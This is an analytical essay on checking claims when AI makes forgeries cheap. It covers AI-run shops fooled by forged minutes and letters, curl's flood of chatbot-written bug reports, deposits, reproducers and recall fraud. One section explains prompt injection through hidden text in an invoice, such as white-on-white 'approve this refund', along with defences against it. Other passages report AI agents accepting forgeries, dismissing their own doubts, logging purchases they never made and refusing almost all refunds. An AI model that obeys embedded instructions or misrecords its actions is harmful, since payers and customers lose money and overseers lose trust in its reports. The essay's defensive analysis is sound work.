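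Xu and colleagues then told the owner's software exactly how the scheme worked and let it keep adapting. The combined score fell but stayed far above the warning's score. They think this is because the most profitable way to exploit the rule is to reveal facts that the engine can check. The result is encouraging for payers that must publish their rules, although it relies on the same doubtful score.

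The old version can also contain false statements, and these can still earn credit, so an owner could plant one early. A new page has no earlier version to check, and neither does a buyer's first photograph of a broken cup. But if Andon Labs had saved the newsroom business's real rules before the journalists arrived, software could have compared Long's papers with them.

### Orders inside the evidence

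Long's minutes were both evidence of a board meeting and an order to stop charging. A claimant can hide such an order, for example by writing "approve this refund" in white letters on a white invoice. A person won't see the words, but a model that reads the file's text may treat them as an instruction. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. It can work because the model receives the payer's rules and the claimant's document together, as text.

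One defence is to train models to put trusted instructions above anything they find in a document. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work on such training but did not test it against forged claims. Another defence is to split the job between a model and an ordinary program. The model reads the invoice and fills in a form with the date, the amount and the seller's name, but cannot make payments. The program then compares the form with the payer's rules and records. A hidden instruction in the invoice could still make the model enter a false amount, but the forger could achieve the same thing by printing a false amount on the invoice.

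VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's own data, agents with narrow, constrained tasks resisted hidden instructions best and broad, autonomous agents did worst. That favours an agent that only reads invoices over one that also sets prices, orders stock and answers customers. Narrowing the task doesn't help against a forged document that contains no instructions.

### What the later versions changed

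Anthropic made several changes in its own offices during the second phase. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item, keep records of customers and orders, and collect payment before ordering. It still couldn't pay suppliers itself, so a person checked each purchase. Anthropic considers the requirement to follow procedures, which made Claudius look up prices and delivery dates before quoting them, among the most effective changes. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed so much at once and its staff had begun to tire of asking for deals.

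The agents remained easy to fool. One employee told Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a certain name for the new chief executive. Claudius accepted this and, after a further suggestion, announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected to run the business. The project's overseers had to take back control.

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test of a later Andon Labs agent, Vendo, with about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune magazine. They asked for firearms and marijuana, among other things, and Vendo refused. One editor then used Claude to forge a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and presented the request as officially approved. Vendo rejected that too. This is a better result than in the earlier newsroom test, where the agent accepted forged documents, but Vendo may have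 refused because of what the editor asked for, whether or not it doubted the letter. A forged letter asking for something harmless, such as free crisps, would have been a stricter test.

Newer models are not always harder to deceive. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, fell for scam suppliers in a simulated vending business and did much worse than earlier Claude models. Claude Opus 5 had the opposite fault in another simulation, where it paid customers just $8.54 in refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. An agent that refuses almost all refunds is hard to cheat, but it isn't judging claims on the facts either.

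### Limits that the agent cannot argue away

The newsroom's $80 limit covered orders but not prices, so the forged minutes cost the business its income without any large purchase. In Anthropic's offices, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved after Seymour arrived, but Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A limit therefore has to cover every way an agent can give money away.

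The limit on what an agent may approve also has to cover the total, not just each claim. If an agent may approve any claim up to $40, a forger with one reusable letter can collect $20,000 from 500 claims. If the agent may approve only $400 a day, the forger gets at most $400 before a person looks at the next claim, though honest claimants who arrive later that day would have to wait. The total matters more as budgets grow. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Andon Labs gave the agent running its San Francisco shop $100,000, a hundred times what Claudius had in the newsroom.

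Ordinary software should enforce the limits, because a model can be persuaded to ignore a written instruction. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that the fact check in their credit scheme helped only when software used the results to reorder the pages. When the search engine received the results only as text in its instructions, the outcome was no better than without the scheme.

The same applies to the records an agent relies on. Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made, then ordered everything the night before the conference. If it had used those records to answer a customer who complained that her order never came, it would have refused an honest claim. Records are safer if the agent can read them but only the courier or the bank can write to them.

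### When a person should decide

People caught several mistakes that both agents had missed. In Anthropic's office, Claudius and Seymour were ready to fix a price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another employee stopped Claudius from hiring a colleague as a security guard for less than the minimum wage. These employees happened to be reading the chat, which is an unreliable way to review an agent's decisions.

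A formal review can also fail. The PlayStation arrived while the newsroom's Claudius still needed Stern's approval for purchases, but Stern was there to see what the agent would do and had no reason to protect its profits. Nobody rewards reviewers on Chinese shopping platforms for stopping a fraud, so they have little reason to be careful either.

The payer also has to decide which claims a person reviews. If the agent chooses, it can dismiss its own doubts, as Seymour did. A firmer rule would send a claim to a reviewer as soon as the agent called a document suspect, and prevent the agent from withdrawing the flag. In the newsroom, the minutes would then have gone to somebody at Andon Labs, who knew that the company had no such board. If 5% of 1,000 claims went to a clerk who spent twenty minutes on each at $24 an hour, the reviews would cost $400, or 40 cents per claim averaged over all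 1,000.

Honest claimants need a way to reach that clerk too. TechRepublic warns that an agent with a hard profit target and a weak process for escalating problems to people may learn that complaints make no difference. A clerk who reviewed only suspicious approvals would never see the customers who were wrongly refused. The payer would also have to let customers appeal and have someone review a random sample of refusals.

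## Bug reports: paying for claims that cost almost nothing to write

A clerk can review a doubtful refund in twenty minutes, but a report of a software flaw can occupy several experts for an afternoon. The people who check such reports can therefore lose a lot of time to false ones, even if they never pay for one. This happened to curl, a free program that moves data across the internet and has an estimated thirty billion installations, in devices from phones to cars. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, has described on his blog and in weekly emails how AI swamped the project first with false reports and then with true ones.

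### How the bounty worked

A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay people who find *vulnerabilities*, flaws an attacker could exploit. curl opened its bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform for such reports. The reporter was the claimant, and curl's security team of seven was the verifier. An outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, later paid the rewards, but the team still did all the checking. Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* puts the rewards at roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one.

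The bounty drew 477 reports in its first five and a half years. About 15% described real vulnerabilities, 19% ordinary bugs and 65% neither. The worst reports did little harm because the team could dismiss them within minutes, but Stenberg was already warning that long, plausible-looking false reports took much more work.

Language models then made good-looking reports easy to write. Stenberg's posts and emails, including *Daniel's week* of 2 January 2026, give these figures:

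| Period | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 86 | about 15% |
| 2025 | 181 | below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | more than one a day by May | 15–16% |

Stenberg estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report took three or four people half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Eight had arrived in the previous week, and some members of the team had only three hours a week for curl. About a fifth of that year's reports were obvious "AI slop" that described flaws a chatbot had made up. He suspected that AI had also misled many of the other reporters.

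When 5% of reports are valid, the team examines 19 others for every vulnerability, which takes 28 to 228 hours at Stenberg's rates. When 15% are valid, it examines fewer than six others, which takes 8 to 68 hours. Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that payments would stop on 31 January. By then the programme had paid over $100,000 and found 87 vulnerabilities.

### A one-dollar lottery ticket

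curl's team checked every bug report, but false ones kept coming, even though in audit theory a payer that checks every claim and always finds the truth deters all cheats. Many reporters had asked a chatbot for a flaw and passed on the answer without knowing whether it was true. Submitting a report took them little effort and gave them a chance of payment.

Let *v* be the probability that a report is valid, *R* the reward and *w* the cost of writing the report. The payer may also demand a deposit, *D*, which it keeps if the report is invalid. A reporter who cares only about his average gain sends the report if

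**v × R − (1 − v) × D − w > 0**

If a bug report costs $1 to write, requires no deposit, and has a 1% chance of earning a $500 reward, the person submitting it gains $4 on average. A hundred such reports cost him $100 and earn him an average of $500, while the team could spend 150 to 1,200 hours on them. If a plausible report took $100 worth of work, as it might have before chatbots, he would need a better than one-in-five chance of being right to make a profit.

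A $10 deposit turns the $4 gain into a loss of $5.90. The bounty payer already holds the deposit, so the penalty still deters someone who uses a new account each time. HackerOne lowers the reputation score of people who send bad reports, but Stenberg found that this hardly deters newcomers, who can open another account the following week.

The right deposit depends on how likely reporters think they are to be right. With a writing cost of $1, their average gains are:

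| Chance the report is valid | $500 reward, no deposit | $500 reward, $10 deposit | No reward, $10 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4 | −$5.90 | −$10.90 |
| 5% | $24 | $14.50 | −$10.50 |
| 15% | $74 | $65.50 | −$9.50 |
| 50% | $249 | $244 | −$6 |

A $10 deposit would not have deterred someone with a 5% chance of being right, roughly the average for curl's reporters in 2025. Deterring him would have taken just over $25. Someone whose chatbot has convinced him that he is probably right would be harder to deter, even if the flaw doesn't exist. If he puts his chances at 50%, it would take a deposit of about $500. Stenberg thinks that many of the people who sent slop sincerely believed they were helping.

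### What a deposit does to honest newcomers

Most people who report a problem to curl have never done so before. If the reward is $500 and the deposit is $10, an honest newcomer with a 15% chance of being right still gains on average, but she will probably lose the deposit, while an expert with an 80% chance will probably get it back. The newcomer may also have no card that works abroad, and $10 is a large sum in some countries. Waiving the deposit for people with a good record would help the experts, who need the waiver least.

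Requiring a deposit without offering a reward is even worse. Someone who finds a flaw by chance and wants nothing for reporting it would have to risk money to help the project. She might keep quiet instead, leaving the flaw for an attacker to find.

The project would also need a fair rule for returning deposits. Stenberg says about 43% of the reports earlier in 2026 described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities. If the project refunded deposits only for vulnerabilities, about 85% of reporters would lose their money. Refunding deposits for ordinary bugs too would reduce that to about 42%. A project that kept the lost deposits would profit from calling reports invalid, but it could avoid this by giving those deposits to charity.

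In 2025, Stenberg considered a refundable fee for submitting a bug report but thought it rather hostile for an open project. In 2026 he added that international payments and disputed charges would create more work, and that a fee would keep out some people with real findings. He preferred to drop the reward, which removes the incentive to submit weak reports in the hope of a payout, without charging anyone.

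### After the payments stopped

Fewer reports arrived in February 2026, possibly because curl had moved to another reporting platform, and some were still slop. curl returned to HackerOne in March. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that slop was no longer a problem. Nearly every reporter now used AI, but most of the reports were very good.

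The end of payments probably explains only a little of this improvement. When Stenberg asked informally on social media, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, described the same trend, which a decision at curl could not have caused. Rewards alone don't explain the earlier flood either, because HackerOne's figures showed no comparable rise at Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties. Better AI models are a more likely cause of the good reports, although ending payments may have driven away some of the people who submitted reports on the off chance of being paid.

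Stenberg had expected to lose some skilled researchers along with the gamblers, but no such loss is visible in the totals. By November, he had counted 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026, while curl had published nine in all of 2025. Some experts may still have left, with AI helping everyone else find enough to make up for it.

The good reports exhausted the team too. In May, 18 arrived within 24 hours. A true report takes more work than a false one, because someone has to write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and explain it to users. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that he was spending almost all his days on reports and that his wife had become worried about his hours. By then, better detection of false claims would not have helped him much.

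Projects also have less reason to pay outsiders to find vulnerabilities when they can search cheaply themselves. If each prompt costs $1 and one in a hundred finds a vulnerability, a project can find one for $100 instead of paying a $500 reward, though it still has to examine all 100 answers. In October 2026, curl joined a free scanning service run by Anthropic, and on 5 November the service sent it 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once.

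### Reports that the verifier can run

Each of those findings came with a *reproducer*, a script or small program meant to trigger the flaw. The team can run the reproducer on its own copy of curl to see whether the flaw appears. A reporter can describe an imaginary crash as convincingly as a real one, but a script can't crash an unaltered copy of curl unless something is wrong with curl.

AI has made genuine reproducers easy to build. Stenberg writes that this used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and is now "just a prompt or two". Reporters can therefore easily supply one for a real bug but not for a false one, so reproducers help distinguish true claims from false ones in a way that photographs of broken cups no longer do.

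In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported curl's most serious vulnerability in years and supplied a complete environment for reproducing it. The team confirmed it within hours, while the typical vulnerability in the bounty's early years took 36 hours to confirm. Similarly, about 200 automated jobs test each proposed change to curl's code before a person spends time on it.

A reproducer can still be misleading. It might contain the faulty code itself or rely on an altered copy of curl, so the team has to run it against a clean copy. The team should also run it on an isolated machine, because it is a program from a stranger.

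More often, a reproducer shows something real that doesn't matter. Of the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner, the curl team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all low-severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The remaining finding was wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg adds that fewer findings were accepted because curl had recently raised its standard for calling a flaw a vulnerability.

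He also complains of AI models that combine curl's options in ways no real user would. Running the script shows that the odd result occurs, but someone who knows how people use curl must judge whether it endangers users. That judgment also depends on what curl's documentation says. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he describes an earlier scan by another Anthropic model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the team kept one. Three of the others described limits that the documentation already mentioned.

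A payer that rewarded every successful demonstration would therefore pay for many trivial problems. At $500 each, the 41 real problems in Anthropic's batch would have cost $20,500, compared with $2,500 for the five vulnerabilities.

### Burying a false statement in a long report

AI-written reports are also very long. Stenberg recorded one of 736 lines in *Daniel's week* of 27 December 2025. As *More Claims, Less Evidence* shows, a fixed number of spot checks reveals less as a text gets longer. If a text has *n* statements, two of them false, and the reader checks five at random, then

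chance of missing both = (n − 5) × (n − 6) ÷ (n × (n − 1))

Suppose half of such texts contain no false statements and the other half contain two. The results are:

| Statements in the text | Chance that five checks miss both false ones | Chance that a text which passes is sound | Checks needed to raise that chance to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 |
| 20 | 55% | 64% | 10 |
| 100 | 90% | 53% | 50 |

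Adding 80 true statements to a 20-statement text makes its two false ones much harder to find. At 100 statements, passing the check raises the reader's confidence only from 50% to 53%. In the experiments, the share of bad texts that passed five checks rose from 22% at 10 statements to 88% at 80, as the formula predicts.

The effect is much weaker if the number of false statements grows in proportion to the length of the text. A knowledgeable reader can also do better than chance by first checking the statement that everything else depends on. Stenberg asks reporters to begin with a short, human-written paragraph explaining the problem and the harm it causes. With that paragraph and a reproducer, the team can test the central claim in one run, however long the rest of the report is.

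Most scientific papers offer no such test. Ma proposes that researchers publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions. The researchers would draw the diagram once, and each reviewer could then check one link at a time. An AI tool could invent a plausible blueprint, but a reviewer would at least know where to look for the missing evidence.

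### Limiting how many claims people can make

A payer that can't reduce the work of checking claims can accept fewer of them. curl refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, a pause Stenberg called a "summer of bliss". The team feared an avalanche of reports when it reopened, but *Daniel's week* of 8 August 2026 counted only seven in the first week, one of which identified a vulnerability. Seven was about the weekly rate in May, so few people seem to have saved up their findings during the pause.

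The pause stopped true reports as well as false ones. At one report a day, with 15% of reports valid, about five vulnerabilities would have waited or gone unreported. Stenberg wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that he did not yet know whether attackers had gained from the pause, though he doubted it. If Tong had found the serious flaw in early July, her report could have waited a month.

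In October 2026, arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers before peer review, set a milder limit of two papers a month per submitter. The cap affects only people who would otherwise have posted more.

A cap applies whether or not a paper is sound, so it limits a productive honest researcher as much as someone posting generated papers, who can recruit other people to submit for him. The archive's computer science section had already tried a more selective rule. Ma reports that since October 2025 it has required survey articles, which summarise existing research, to pass peer review elsewhere first. That rule relies on reviewers reading the papers, but Ma cites a *Nature* report that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for one major AI conference.

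### Checking a random share of papers

A journal or archive could instead leave the number of papers unchanged and thoroughly check a random few, by rerunning the code or repeating the analysis. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) offers a model that helps show how many it would need to check. In the model, reviewers verify a paper with probability *q* and otherwise judge it by its appearance. Each researcher divides her effort between making the work correct and making it look good.

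Suppose the first hour spent on correctness raises her score by one point, and an hour of polishing raises it by 1.5 points if nobody verifies the paper. She will spend no time on correctness unless reviewers verify more than a third of papers. If AI makes polishing more effective, so that an hour gains four points, reviewers must verify more than three-quarters. When checking capacity is fixed and already too small, doubling the number of papers also halves *q*.

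These shares are high because a paper that fails verification only gets the low score it deserves. With a heavy enough penalty, the deterrence condition allows far fewer audits, though checking 1% of papers would still require a penalty about 99 times what a false paper gains its author. Losing a career might be that severe, because a researcher publishes under her own name and can't easily start again, unlike a bug reporter with a pseudonym. But an honest mistake can look like fraud, so each false alarm could end an honest researcher's career.

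You et al. want AI tools to raise *q* by testing the evidence in papers. They warn against tools that predict reviewers' scores, because these would judge more papers without verifying more of them. Ma notes that automated checkers still miss many significant errors, so human experts would have to do much of the checking for now.

Random checks suit papers better than bug reports. An archive can post an unchecked paper and let readers judge it, but curl's maintainers can't safely ignore an unchecked report or change the code based on it. Since 26 October 2026, they have asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public so that volunteers can help assess every one. The most serious reports stay private because attackers can read public ones too.

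### False claims for recalled products

Limits and deposits work poorly for product recalls, because a manufacturer offering refunds, repairs or replacements for dangerous goods needs as many real owners as possible to come forward. In April 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission asked for information about fraudulent recall claims, including AI-generated ones. Foley & Lardner's *When Recalls Go Rogue* summarises the twenty comments the commission received by 15 June.

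Sedgwick, which manages recalls, described one case with 20,000 suspect claims. Companies would once have paid such claims and reported them to the regulator as products dealt with. If a recall covers 100,000 dangerous heaters, and 30,000 owners respond while cheats add 20,000 claims, the recall appears to have reached half the heaters instead of 30%. The regulator might then stop pressing the manufacturer to find the other owners.

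Several commenters, including Truepic, which sells the service, recommended live photographs taken through an app. Others called returning the product the most reliable safeguard. A return proves that the claimant had the heater and stops anyone from using or reselling it. But some owners won't bother to pack and post a bulky appliance, and if they keep using it, their homes remain at risk of fire.

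The Toy Association suggested companies could ask for only the smallest critical part. An owner could cut off a heater's cord and mail it in an envelope, which would disable the heater and give the manufacturer something an image generator can't make.
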